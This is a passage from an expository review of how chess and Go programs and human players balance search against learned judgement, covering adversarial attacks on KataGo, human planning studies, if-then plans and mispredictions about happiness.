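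When all three networks learned from the same million games, the action-value network rated 492 points above the one that copied Stockfish's moves, and the state-value network rated 257 points above it. But each position has only one state value and about 30 moves to evaluate, so the action-value network had received about 30 times as much training data. With 40 million examples each, the action-value network led by 252 points and the state-value network by 264, which is no real difference. Both still did better than the copying network, and the researchers suspect this is because the best move alone carries no information about how good the alternatives were.

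The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, compared with 99.8% for the version of Stockfish that supplied its training data. It could not have memorised most of the answers, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data. Against other programs, its rating was 2299. Part of the difference may come from how the two groups of players are rated, but programs also exploit tactical mistakes more reliably than people do.

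The network had trouble finishing games it was winning. It sorted the chance of winning into 128 bands, and a mate in three moves and a mate in five both fell into the top band. In one game it played a check that would mate in five when a quicker mate was available. Because it had no memory of its previous moves, it could switch to another winning plan on each turn and fail to win, like the agent that kept moving its rook back and forth in a won ending. To address this, the researchers had the program, which otherwise played without search, use Stockfish's search whenever the top five moves all scored above 99%.

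The network also couldn't detect when a move would repeat a position for the third time and allow a draw, because its input described the current board but not the earlier positions, so the researchers added a separate check. A smaller version of the network played much worse when the pieces started in a shuffled order, and its rating fell from 2054 to 1539.

### When a network finds the winning move and plays another

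A program with no search tree may still do something like looking ahead inside its network. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) studied the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, which represents each of the 64 squares separately. In puzzles the network solved, its first move depended on information about the square where the third move of the winning line would land.

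Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined this network's failures. The network has 15 layers, each processing the output of the one before. The researchers applied its final move-choosing step to the intermediate layers to see what it would have played if it had stopped there. In many puzzles, it would have played the winning move at an intermediate layer but ended up playing a different one. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", compared with 23,601 puzzles of the same kind that the network solved. About 87% of the forgotten solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68% of cases the network played a quiet move instead.

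The look-ahead seemed to work normally in these puzzles. In one, the network gave the winning move a probability of 5.8%. Cutting a single internal connection, which carried information from the square of the third move back to that of the first, reduced this to 1.0%. So the later moves were affecting the choice, but something else outweighed them. The researchers found that the last layers shifted towards protecting the king and reducing the opponent's threats. When they altered the network's internal activity to put less weight on those threats, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change solved 519 more but lost 129 that the network had previously solved. This is good evidence that a learned preference for safety causes many of the failures, though it doesn't show how the network implements that preference.

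In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, the network's value output gave a better score to the position after the winning move than to the position after the move the network played. The network could therefore evaluate two positions correctly and still play the move that led to the worse one.

Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, tried to correct such failures with further training. They argued that a network trained to copy the results of a search is not ideally prepared to play without one. They had a stronger Leela network play against itself without search, rewarding moves that improved its estimated chances and penalising it for dropping moves that the original network had rated highly. After 2,000 training steps, its accuracy had risen from 93.9% to 94.9% on 100,000 puzzles, and from 77% to 81% on mates in four. Its playing strength improved by at most 17 rating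 points, and some of that may be luck, since the researchers picked the best of many training configurations.

This training mostly helped where the network had already come close to the right move. In 71% of the positions that the original network got wrong, the right move was its second choice. But the training fixed none of the 390 positions where the original network had given the right move a probability below 5%. A network that learns from the moves it tries has little chance to learn about a move it almost never plays.

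The researchers also trained a copy of the network directly on puzzle solutions. Its accuracy rose to 96.8%, but its rating fell by 258 points, and it lost 730 of 1,000 games against the original. Miłosz and colleagues attribute the weaker play to the difference between the puzzles and the positions in the network's own games. Every puzzle has a strong move to find, but a daring sacrifice loses a piece for nothing in most positions of a real game.

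### Paying for search in advance

These networks play without searching, but most of their skill comes from earlier searches. In the 8,864 days of computation behind the DeepMind network, Stockfish could have chosen about 510 million moves at 1.5 seconds each, enough for one player's moves in nearly 13 million games. The network saves computation overall only if people use it enough to make up for that computation and the training. The 2026 network's extra training used no search, but it started from a network that had learned from millions of searched positions.

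Search during play can also take longer over a difficult position, while a single pass through a network uses the same amount of computation for every position. Before its extra training, the network that Miłosz and colleagues used solved 99.9% of mates in one but 58% of mates in five. Search can also correct errors that remain after a network has been trained on search results. Sandmann and colleagues tested the forgotten puzzles with the search that normally produces Leela's training data, and it favoured the correct move in 99.4% of them.

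### Blind spots in superhuman Go programs

Attacks on Go programs have shown that search cannot correct every error of judgement. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a board, and a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. This adversary could run KataGo's network to predict its replies, but KataGo did not learn from the games between them.

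When KataGo played without search, the first adversary got it to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The researchers blocked this with a rule against early passing, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. A second adversary, trained against the protected version, got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often changed its estimate only one move before the capture. The adversary was not good at Go in general, and amateur players could beat it.

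The researchers also tested the second adversary against KataGo without the passing rule, varying how many steps of tree search KataGo used for each move:

| KataGo's search per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|
| None | 100% of 1,000 |
| 4,096 steps | 97.3% of 1,000 |
| 1 million steps | 82% of 50 |
| 10 million steps | 72% of 50 |

With 4,096 search steps per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Ten million steps take over an hour per move even on high-end home computers. More search helped, but far less than one might expect, probably because the search uses the same network to suggest moves and to score the resulting positions. If the network misjudges rings, the search may find the danger only by following a line of play all the way to the capture. A Go expert on the research team learned the trick from the adversary's games and used it to win more than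 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the new version won all 50 games of one test against the original adversary, using only 32 steps of search per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games against the new version, even when the new version searched 4,096 steps per move.

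Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was the developers' own approach, which had been under way for over a year. A newly trained adversary still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version of KataGo, even when KataGo used 65,536 steps per move. The second defence trained KataGo and an adversary against each other for nine rounds. The final KataGo usually beat the adversaries from earlier rounds, but the last adversary won 42% of games against it at 65,536 steps. The researchers then trained another adversary separately, using less than 5% of the computation that had gone into the defended program. It won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 steps but only 4% at 4,096, so the defence had made the program harder to exploit.

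For the third defence, the researchers replaced KataGo's usual type of network, which analyses the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer. They suspected that the old design made large rings hard to recognise. The new program played at about the level of top human players, but an adversary using a ring attack still beat it in 78% of games. The network design is therefore unlikely to be the cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suggest that self-play may be responsible, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never face an opponent that exploits its mistakes.

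The successful ring attacks differed mainly in the size and position of the ring and in the stones inside it. A person who understands one of them can defend against the others about as easily, but the programs had to learn each variant separately. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them. The researchers therefore recommend looking for ways to generate varied attacks with less computation, so that a program can train against many more of them.

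## Four-in-a-row and chess players: what improves with practice

Researchers can measure how much a chess program depends on search by switching the search off, but they cannot do this to a person. Psychologists have argued since the 1940s about what makes strong players strong. Some think experts see more when they look at a board, so good moves occur to them quickly. Others think experts look further ahead.

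### Seeing better or looking further ahead

Adriaan de Groot, a Dutch psychologist and chess master, ran the best-known early experiments between 1938 and 1943. He gave players an unfamiliar position from a real game and asked them to choose a move as they would in a tournament, while thinking aloud. His subjects included two world champions, Alexander Alekhine and Max Euwe. Masters chose better moves than weaker players but did not calculate deeper, though de Groot wrote in *Thought and Choice in Chess* (1978), the English edition of his 1946 thesis, that he had expected both.

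Masters soon concentrated on good moves, while weaker players spent much of their time working out the consequences of bad ones. According to Gobet's *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, de Groot judged that Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes. Even the weaker players were experts, so this comparison doesn't show that beginners look as far ahead as masters.

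De Groot also showed players a position for a few seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory, and the stronger players remembered more. He used only four subjects, as *A Chess-Position Memory Test (from Adriaan de Groot)* (2009) notes, and he was one of them, but many later experiments found the same result.

In *Perception in Chess* (1973), Chase and Simon tested whether masters simply have better memories. They showed positions with about 25 pieces, for five seconds each, to a master, a good club player and a beginner. On positions from real games, the master put about 16 pieces on the right squares at the first attempt, the club player eight and the beginner four. When Chase and Simon scrambled the pieces, the master did no better than the others, and all three did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

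Chase and Simon concluded that masters remember familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks. If short-term memory holds about five items, a master who remembers more than 20 pieces must be storing four or five pieces in each chunk. They also thought that recognising these patterns brings good moves to mind, so a master who speaks of "seeing" the right move is describing the experience accurately.

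The memory test doesn't establish this last step, because someone who has studied thousands of games could remember positions well because of that study and play well for another reason. Gobet and Simon (1996) also corrected the result for scrambled boards, reporting in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* that stronger players remember more of these too. Chunks could still explain this, since a random arrangement can contain a few familiar groups by chance.

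### Taking away the time to search

Garry Kasparov sometimes played four to eight strong opponents at once, which left him much less time for each move. In *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, Gobet and Simon (1996) found that his results in these matches corresponded to a rating only slightly below his usual one. They took this as evidence that recognition matters more than looking ahead, since experts who depend mainly on looking ahead should play much worse when they have little time for it.

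In 2003, Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst argued the opposite from games between top grandmasters. They used a chess program to count blunders, defined as moves at least one and a half pawns worse than the program's choice. The grandmasters made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in classical games, with about three minutes per move, and 6.85 in rapid games, with less than 30 seconds per move. Chabris and Hearst called this difference substantial.

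Gobet replied that the same figures could support pattern recognition as the explanation for their skill. Players had less than a sixth of the usual time but made only 36.5% more blunders, or about two more in every 1,000 moves. He argued that if search were the key to their skill, cutting the number of positions they could examine by a factor of six should have caused a larger increase in blunders.

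But the time a search takes grows exponentially with its depth. If a player considers three moves at each turn, cutting the thinking time by five-sixths reduces the search depth by less than two moves. So one might expect only a small increase in blunders even if search matters a great deal. The blunder count also leaves out the small errors that, as Gobet noted, decide many games between grandmasters.

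Other experimenters asked players to choose moves while counting backwards, a task meant to disrupt search but not recognition. Kuperwajs and colleagues cite this work and some of the time-pressure studies as evidence that search is important, because the interference affected experts more than novices. The inference depends on the distraction leaving recognition intact, which is hard to check.

The two sides also agree more than their argument suggests. In *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible* (1998), Gobet and Simon defended a theory in which recognition helps players search. Gobet had already built a computer model based on this idea, which recognises patterns both in the current position and in the positions it generates while searching ahead. Familiar patterns help it search deeper by suggesting moves, but they also let it stop sooner by supplying an evaluation. In simulations,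 average search depth still increased with skill. A policy network guides tree search in much the same way.

### A game small enough to model

Chess is so complicated that psychologists have struggled to build models that predict an individual player's moves. Many laboratory tasks are too simple, ending after two or three choices and leaving experts no room to plan further than novices. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) uses a game of intermediate complexity. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a row in any direction wins. The game has about 1.2 × 10^16 unfinished positions, but its rules take a few seconds to learn.

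The model of a human player starts with a heuristic evaluation, which gives a weight to each type of pattern, such as two pieces that could still become four in a row, or three pieces with the fourth square empty. Suppose a pair is worth 1 and a three is worth 4. If Black has one of each and White has two pairs, the position scores 5 − 2 = 3 for Black. The full formula also adds value for pieces near the centre and adjusts the weights for whose turn it is, since a player with a three can win at once if it is their turn, but otherwise the opponent can block it.

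The model then uses best-first search, which applies the minimax rule to one line of play at a time, always extending the line that currently looks best for both sides. In one example, Black's two candidate moves score 2.3 and 1.8, so the model examines White's replies to the first. White's best reply lowers that move's score to 0.3, so the model turns to the second move next. It discards any move that scores much worse than the best alternative, and after each step it has a fixed chance of stopping and playing the best move found so far.

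To imitate lapses of attention, the model randomly ignores some patterns. Before each move, it drops each possible pattern at each place on the board with a fixed probability, and leaves the dropped patterns out of its evaluation throughout the search. With a drop rate of 20%, it misses a given threat on one move in five. It can even discard a winning move because it dropped the four-in-a-row pattern that the move completes.

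The researchers adjusted ten numbers in the model, including the pattern weights, to fit each person's moves. In games between 40 people, the fitted models predicted 40.8% of the moves not used in the fitting. A random guess would be right less than 6% of the time with half the board empty. Removing either the search or the lapses from the model made its predictions worse. Eye-tracking also supported the lapses. In most of the examined positions where a player seemed to have missed an obvious move, the player had not looked at that square.

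### What practice changed

The researchers summarised each fitted model by three measures. Planning depth is the average length of the line of play that the model ends up rating highest, counting each side's moves separately. The drop rate measures lapses of attention. The quality of the heuristic evaluation is the correlation between the scores it gives positions before any search and their exact values, which the researchers estimated with a very long search.

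In the learning experiment, 30 people played against computer opponents in five sessions. Their average rating rose by 90 points on the Elo scale, the standard rating system in chess. A player with a 90-point lead can expect to score about 63% against the lower-rated player. The researchers estimated how much each measure contributed to the gain, and later compared the changes with data from 1,000 randomly chosen users of a mobile app who had each played at least 100 games:

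| Measure | Change over five laboratory sessions | Contribution to the 90 points | Change over 100 games on the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning depth | Rose by about one move | +36 | Rose |
| Lapses of attention | Fell by about 5 percentage points | +46 | Fell |
| Quality of heuristic evaluation | Fell slightly | −7 | Rose |

These contributions add up to 75 points, leaving about 15 points of the improvement unexplained. The estimated contributions of planning and attention differ by less than the uncertainty in the estimates, so the experiment doesn't show that attention mattered more. Participants also played slightly faster in later sessions, so taking longer doesn't explain why they planned further.

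In the laboratory, people improved without getting better at weighing the patterns on the board. Players on the app did get better at it, but they started lower, with an evaluation quality of 0.48 in their first 20 games compared with 0.53 in the first laboratory session. At the rate they improved, they would have reached roughly the laboratory group's starting level by their last 20 games. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that the laboratory participants already knew roughly what each pattern was worth and had little left to learn.

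In four-in-a-row, players can easily guess that three in a row is better than two. In chess and Go, many important features are not obvious, and players learn them only through long experience or from a teacher. The researchers therefore expect heuristic evaluation to matter more for expertise in those games. The four-in-a-row result shows that people can have a reasonable heuristic evaluation early on and still improve a lot by searching further and overlooking less.

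### Deeper planning without stronger play

In another experiment, 30 people played with a limit of 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. The fitted planning depth was greater when they had more time, as one would expect if it measures how much they calculate, but they did not play better.

A possible explanation from the model is that people also overlooked more patterns at the longest time limit, which cancelled the benefit of planning further. A player who looks five moves ahead but misses the opponent's three in a row will lose before carrying out the plan. It is less clear why people would overlook more when they had more time. The time limits also had a weaker effect than their lengths suggest, because participants used only a fraction of the available time on average.

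Van Opheusden and colleagues also tested whether people use the same judgement when they evaluate a position as when they choose a move. After playing against the computer, 40 people rated their winning chances in 84 positions on a seven-point scale. A third of the positions were won, a third drawn and a third lost. The researchers fitted the model to each person's moves and used it to predict that person's ratings. The predicted ratings correlated with the actual ratings at 0.38. The models also predicted 58.6% of choices in a task where people chose which of two moves was better, compared with 50% for guessing.

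These results are modest, partly because the researchers chose difficult positions. They suggest that players draw on some of the same knowledge in both tasks. They don't show whether people are better at judging positions than at finding moves, because the researchers used the ratings to test the model's predictions.

### What planning depth inferred from moves can show

Van Opheusden and colleagues inferred how many moves ahead a person was thinking by finding the version of their model that best matched the person's choices. Because nobody can observe this depth directly, the estimates depend on the model.

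The fitted depths were mostly between four and six moves, more than participants said they planned and more than earlier studies had found. Two features of the model help explain this. It adds random error to every evaluation, and the errors build up along a line of play, so it plans later moves more loosely than the first few. It also stops at random and often keeps searching after its choice has settled, whereas people tend to stop when more thought is unlikely to change their move. When the researchers gave the model a stopping rule like people's, the estimated depths fell. People's choices alone cannot determine exactly how that rule should work, so the experiment does not establish how many moves ahead anyone looked.

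The increase with practice is better supported. It appeared with a range of stopping rules, and stronger players planned further and overlooked less under every version of the model where the comparison made sense. There was also evidence from where players looked, not just from what they chose. The squares the model searched resembled those that ten players looked at while deciding, including for moves up to seven steps ahead.

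A more basic difficulty is that recognition can look like search. A player who has learned that a certain arrangement of pieces always wins in three moves will choose the same move as someone who worked out all three. If the model doesn't include that arrangement, it can match the choice only by searching further. The researchers tried adding some three-piece patterns to the model and found no sign that extra patterns would change their conclusion, but they acknowledge they cannot rule this out.

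A memory experiment by van Opheusden and colleagues suggests that the two abilities improve together. Nineteen people who had completed the five sessions and 19 who had never played saw positions for ten seconds and then rebuilt them from memory. In one position, 16 of the experienced players correctly placed a three in a row, compared with eight of the others. The researchers propose that experienced players take in the important patterns more quickly, which lets them evaluate more positions in the same time and so look further ahead.

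In *Searching for answers*, Gobet and Waters (2023) accepted that the four-in-a-row study showed players searching deeper as they improved, although Gobet had long argued for the importance of recognition. Kuperwajs and colleagues, whose review shares two authors with that study, describe the roles of search and recognition in chess as still hotly contested. They mention one compromise, in which better search turns novices into experts and better recognition turns experts into grandmasters. They also note that nobody yet has a step-by-step theory of how people plan in chess.

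### Branches that begin with a loss

People cannot follow every line of play, so they must decide which ones to ignore. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe an experiment in which Quentin Huys and others asked people to move through a network of states, choosing between two options at each step. People gained or lost money with every step. The researchers designed the network so that the best route sometimes began with a large loss, which later gains more than made up for. People considered several routes, but they tended to stop exploring a route if it began with a large loss.

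Suppose one route loses 70 points and then gains 140, while another loses 20 and then gains 20. The first is better by 70 points, but a person who rejects it after the first step will never find out. An alpha-beta cut is safer because it removes only moves that cannot affect the choice. Human pruning can remove the best plan, but it reduces the work much more, since dropping one of two options at the first step halves the routes left to consider.

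In chess, this habit would make sacrifices hard to find. Leela's network often rejects them too, though perhaps for a different reason.

People seem to prefer some ways of saving effort to others. In another task that Kuperwajs and colleagues describe, people traced the most rewarding path through a field of discs scrolling down a screen. They saved effort by planning less far ahead or revising their plans less often, rather than by estimating the rewards less precisely.

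### Deciding when to think

A chess player with ten minutes for the whole game also has to decide which moves to spend more time on. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025) studied this in 12.5 million Lichess games in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*.

The researchers measured how much thinking could help in each position by comparing two moves chosen by Stockfish. The first was its choice when it looked only one move ahead, which stood for a player's first impression. The second was its choice after a search 15 moves deep. They used the deep search to estimate the chance of winning after each move, then subtracted the first move's chance from the second's. If the first impression leads to a 40% chance of winning and the better move to a 70% chance, the benefit of thinking is 0.3. If both searches choose the same move, the benefit is zero.

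In one example of a position where thinking is very valuable, taking a pawn with Black's queen looks best at first. A deeper search shows that this lets White sacrifice a rook and force checkmate, and that Black can prevent it by offering to exchange queens.

Players spent longer on positions where thinking was more valuable. In games with ten minutes per player, they took about 6.7 seconds longer on average when the benefit of thinking was 0.4 than when it was zero. In one-minute games, the difference was about 0.67 seconds. The pattern was modestly stronger among higher-rated players. Within a single game, the correlation between thinking time and benefit was typically 0.1 to 0.2, so most of the variation in thinking time had other causes.

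A player cannot know the benefit of thinking beforehand. Russek and colleagues therefore also calculated an expected benefit, treating the player's first impression of each move as uncertain. Thinking has a good chance of changing the choice when two moves seem about equally good and either could turn out much better or worse, but not when one move seems far better than the rest and the estimates are reliable. Expected benefit predicted thinking time better than actual benefit did. Players took longer over uncertain positions even when their first choice would have turned out to be best.

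The calculation still assumes knowledge that players would not have. It estimates the uncertainty of each move from how much the deep search changed the move's score, which a real player would have to guess from experience. The result shows that people spend their time roughly as if they could make such guesses, but not how they do it.

Russek and colleagues also estimated how much losing time reduces a player's chance of winning, by comparing how often players won from similar positions with different amounts of time left. Losing a few seconds matters little to a player with plenty of time and much more to one who is about to run out. A player who weighed this loss against the benefit of thinking longer would spend more time on more important positions, though each further increase in the benefit would add less time. Real players showed this pattern. Such a player would also speed up steadily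 as time ran down, but real players were slowest in the middle of their available time and faster at both ends. They may have moved quickly at the start because they had prepared their opening moves.

Time spent thinking may also improve a player's later judgement. Schut, Russek and colleagues found in *Learning in online chess increases with more time spent thinking* (2025) that players learned more when they spent longer thinking and had more varied experience. This fits Chase and Simon's view that practice turns slow, conscious reasoning into fast perception. AlphaZero's policy network similarly learns from the results of search during training. A grandmaster who sees the right move at once may therefore be drawing on searches made years earlier, which a test of how far ahead the grandmaster looks today would not detect.

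## Everyday goals: what a concrete plan adds, and whether people know what they want

The rules of a game define which outcomes are good, so the player only has to work out which moves lead to them. Outside games, people may not know how to get what they want, but they may also be mistaken or undecided about what they want.

In Book III of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle claims that we deliberate about means, not ends. A doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal, or an orator about whether to persuade. They take the end as given and look for ways to achieve it.

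He describes searching backward from the goal. In an example from his *Metaphysics*, a doctor reasons that a patient will be healthy if the body is in a balanced state, that warmth will produce this state, and so on, until the chain reaches something the doctor can do immediately, which is where the treatment begins. If the chain leads to something impossible, people abandon it.

Aristotle's claim fits a doctor at work better than a student deciding whether to become a doctor. But the Greek phrase that is translated as "means" is literally "the things toward the ends". In the 1970s the philosopher David Wiggins argued that it also covers working out what would count as achieving an end. Someone who wants to live well, for example, has to decide what living well consists of before looking for ways to do it.

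### If-then plans

Psychologists have studied what happens when people who already have a goal also plan when, where and how they will act on it. Peter Gollwitzer named such a plan an implementation intention in 1993. It usually takes the form "If situation X arises, then I will do Y." Someone who wants to eat better might decide, "If I get hungry at work, then I will go out and buy a salad." An if-then plan is like a single entry in a policy.

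*Promoting the translation of intentions into action by implementation intentions* describes two processes that may make these plans work. The person notices the chosen situation more readily, and noticing it brings the planned action to mind.

In a 1997 study, students named a difficult personal project. According to Yu-kai Chou's *Implementation Intentions*, 62% of those with a plan completed it, compared with 22% of those without one. But the students chose for themselves whether to plan, so the planners may simply have been more determined.

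Sarah Milne, Sheina Orbell and Paschal Sheeran avoided this problem in 2002 by randomly assigning 248 students to three groups. Two groups read material about heart disease and how exercise reduces the risk. A week later, one of them also wrote down a day, time and place for at least 20 minutes of vigorous exercise during the following week. The third group did neither. In that following week, 91% of the planners reported exercising, compared with 35% of those who had only read the material and 38% of the third group.

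The reading material strengthened students' intentions to exercise, but they exercised no more than students who had not read it. Writing a plan greatly increased how much they exercised without strengthening their intentions any further. The main weakness is that students reported their own exercise, and those who had written a plan may have been reluctant to admit ignoring it.

### What 642 tests found

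Few later experiments found effects this large. Researchers usually report the effect of planning as d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. In 2006, *Implementation intentions and goal achievement* combined 94 tests and found an average d of 0.65. *The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2025) combined 642 tests, covering thoughts and feelings as well as behaviour. According to the Behavioral Scientist's *Implementation intentions*, the average d in those tests was 0.36 overall and 0.27 for behaviour change alone.

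Studies that find no benefit are less likely to reach publication, which makes the average look too high. Sheeran and colleagues corrected for this in two ways. A method called trim-and-fill looks for a gap where small studies with weak results ought to be and adds imaginary studies to fill it. Robust Bayesian meta-analysis averages over many models of how publication might favour some results over others. The two corrections gave very different answers. The last column of this table converts each d into the chance that a randomly chosen planner does better than a randomly chosen person without a plan, assuming that results in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread:

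| Estimate | d | Chance that the planner does better |
|---|---|---|
| All outcomes, uncorrected | 0.36 | 60% |
| Behaviour only, uncorrected | 0.27 | 58% |
| All outcomes, after trim-and-fill | 0.35 | 60% |
| All outcomes, after robust Bayesian correction | 0.15 | 54% |

With no effect, the chance would be 50%. Trim-and-fill tends to correct too little when journals favour statistically significant results, so the lower figure deserves more weight. Its 95% interval, 0.08 to 0.22, excludes zero. Neither corrected figure is for behaviour alone, and the uncorrected effect on behaviour was already smaller.

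Plans worked better when they had an if-then form, when people rehearsed them, and when people were highly motivated to reach the goal. The average effect of plans with a clear if-then form was 0.43. In *A systematic review and meta-analysis on the effectiveness of if-then plans*, Melum and Martiny-Huenger (2026) note that these tests lean towards laboratory studies in which researchers wrote the plan. They looked instead at experiments on eating more fruit and vegetables in daily life, and counted only plans that linked something a person could notice to something they could do immediately. A plan to go running on Thursday at six would not qualify. In 12 comparisons with 2,399 people, those with if-then plans reported eating 0.29 more portions a day than those without. This is a few mouthfuls, or about 23 grams if a portion is 80 grams.

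These figures also came from what people said they ate. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions* cites an earlier review of planning and health, where effects ranged from 0.19 to 0.77 for self-reported behaviour but only from 0.14 to 0.37 for objectively measured behaviour.

### Not knowing how, forgetting and not wanting to enough

People who fail to act on a goal may not know what to do, may forget to do it, or may not want the result enough to make the effort. Only the first is a failure of search. A study that compares planners with non-planners can mix all three causes.

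Most of the evidence on if-then plans concerns people who already know what to do. The students in the exercise experiment knew how to go for a run. In a 1997 experiment by Orbell, Sarah Hodgkins and Sheeran, women intended to examine their breasts for lumps during the following month. All of those who had planned when and where to do it reported doing it, compared with 53% of the others. Of the women who intended to do it but did not, 70% said they had forgotten. A plan tied to a particular time and place helps people remember, as a phone reminder might.

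If-then plans do not seem to solve the separate problem of weak motivation. *The Interplay Between Goal Intentions and Implementation Intentions* (Sheeran, Webb and Gollwitzer, 2005) found that plans helped people who were strongly committed to a goal, but not those who were weakly committed. Stronger motivation is not enough either. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) combined 47 experiments that had strengthened people's intentions. Intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations on average, but behaviour changed by only 0.36.

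Asking people about a goal can affect their motivation or memory. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* combined 116 tests and found that people were more likely to do something after answering a question about whether they intended or expected to do it. The average effect was 0.24, or 0.15 after a trim-and-fill adjustment for publication bias. A planning experiment therefore needs a comparison group that also thinks about the goal. Most of the 94 tests in the 2006 analysis had one.

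People can also know what they want without knowing how to achieve it. In 2010, Shahzeen Attari and colleagues asked 505 Americans to name the most effective thing they could do to save energy. Most suggested using things less, such as turning off lights, whereas experts recommend more efficient appliances. Participants also underestimated the energy that 15 activities used or saved, by a factor of 2.8 on average. An if-then plan might help them turn off the light more reliably when they leave a room, but they still would not know that replacing an old appliance could save much more.

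### Having a goal without looking for ways to reach it

Anna Salamon (2010), in *Humans are not automatically strategic*, argued that people often fail to look for good ways to reach their goals. Her essay starts from another writer's example of a man who wants above all to be a great comedian and decides to improve by watching old episodes of the cartoon *Garfield and Friends*. Salamon thought his choice could be explained without supposing that he secretly feared success. She compared his situation to that of a randomly chosen eight-year-old taking a calculus test, who will fail because most possible answers are wrong and nothing guides the child to the right ones. Most ways of pursuing a goal are also ineffective, she argued, and people will not find the effective ones unless something directs them there.

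According to Salamon, people usually remember their goal and then do something that feels related to it. They do not automatically ask how they would know if they had succeeded, find out how others have done it, or test several methods and keep the ones that work. Her examples are people who type with two fingers for hours every day but never try a typing course, and people who train for years "to make money" without spending a few hours comparing salaries. She suggests that our ability to reason in words has developed further than the motivational systems that control most of our behaviour, so we can agree that a method would help and still not use it.

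The essay offers examples rather than data, but a strike on the London Underground in February 2014 provided something close to a test. The strike closed some stations for two days, forcing many commuters to find another route. Shaun Larcom, Ferdinand Rauch and Tim Willems studied travel-card records and found that about 5% of the affected commuters kept to their new route afterward. These people made the same journey every working day and could easily have timed an alternative, but they found the route they preferred only when they couldn't use the old one. The effect was larger in areas where the Underground map distorts distances more, which suggests that the map had misled some commuters about their options.

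The other 95% went back to their old routes, and many of them may already have had the best one. Searching also takes time, so settling for a good enough option, which Simon called satisficing, can be sensible. Larcom and colleagues argued that searching took too little time to explain their result. For larger decisions, such as choosing a career, trying the alternatives may take years.

When someone chooses an ineffective method, we may also have misunderstood their goal. A follow-up essay, *Humans are not automatically strategic inner work edition* (2026), asks why someone who wants to learn Chinese downloads Duolingo. Perhaps they have not looked for anything better, or perhaps they want a pleasant pastime, or to feel like someone who is learning Chinese, and the app serves that goal well. Salamon's own list of things we fail to do begins with asking ourselves what we are trying to achieve,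 and later includes checking that we really want it.

### Wrong predictions about happiness

The main objection to treating planning as the hard part is that people misjudge outcomes too. Affective forecasting is predicting how one will feel in the future. In 1998, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues asked assistant professors how happy they would be in the years after learning whether they had won tenure, a permanent post. They also asked former assistant professors, who had already had the decision, how happy they were. Both groups used a seven-point scale:

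| Tenure decision | Predicted happiness in the first five years | Reported happiness in the first five years |
|---|---|---|
| Granted | 5.9 | 5.2 |
| Denied | 3.4 | 4.7 |

The professors predicted that tenure would make a difference of 2.5 points, but the reported difference was about 0.5, small enough to be due to chance. Gilbert and colleagues suggested that people overlook how well they will adapt, for example by finding reasons to prefer the life they ended up with. But one group made the predictions and another reported the results, so some of the gap may reflect differences between the groups.

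In 2012, Linda Levine and colleagues argued that many such studies exaggerate the error. Someone asked to predict how they will feel if their candidate loses an election probably assumes the question means how they will feel about the loss. If researchers later ask how they feel in general, the answer will also reflect unrelated things, such as their dinner and the weather. When Levine and colleagues asked about the event both times, people's predictions were much more accurate. Timothy Wilson and Gilbert replied that people had also overestimated their feelings in studies that did this.

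*Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* notes that studies variously find overestimates, underestimates and accurate predictions. People seem to be good at predicting whether an experience will be pleasant or unpleasant, as *Do We Know What We Enjoy* observes. They can also be fairly good at predicting how strong a feeling will be. In *Using emotion to guide decisions*, people predicted the intensity of their emotions more accurately than their frequency or duration. Medical students who predicted intensity more accurately were also more satisfied with their hospital training programmes several months later, though this does not show that better predictions led them to choose better programmes.

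Misjudging how much better one outcome is than another can change a decision, even if the person ranks them correctly. Suppose an assistant professor cares only about happiness and can raise the chance of tenure from 50% to 90% by working every weekend, which lowers happiness by 0.5 points. If getting tenure adds 2.5 points over the same period, the expected gain is 0.4 × 2.5 = 1 point, and the work is worth it. If tenure adds only 0.5 points, it is still the better outcome, but the expected gain is 0.2 points and the work is not worth it.

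People may want tenure for the freedom to do their research, whether or not it makes them happier. If so, they can be wrong about how happy tenure will make them without being wrong about what they want.

### Choosing one bet and putting a higher price on the other

The professors had to predict something uncertain. But people can also give inconsistent judgements when they know everything relevant about their options. In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked students to choose between pairs of bets like these:

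| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% chance of winning $4 | 1% chance of losing $1 | $3.95 |
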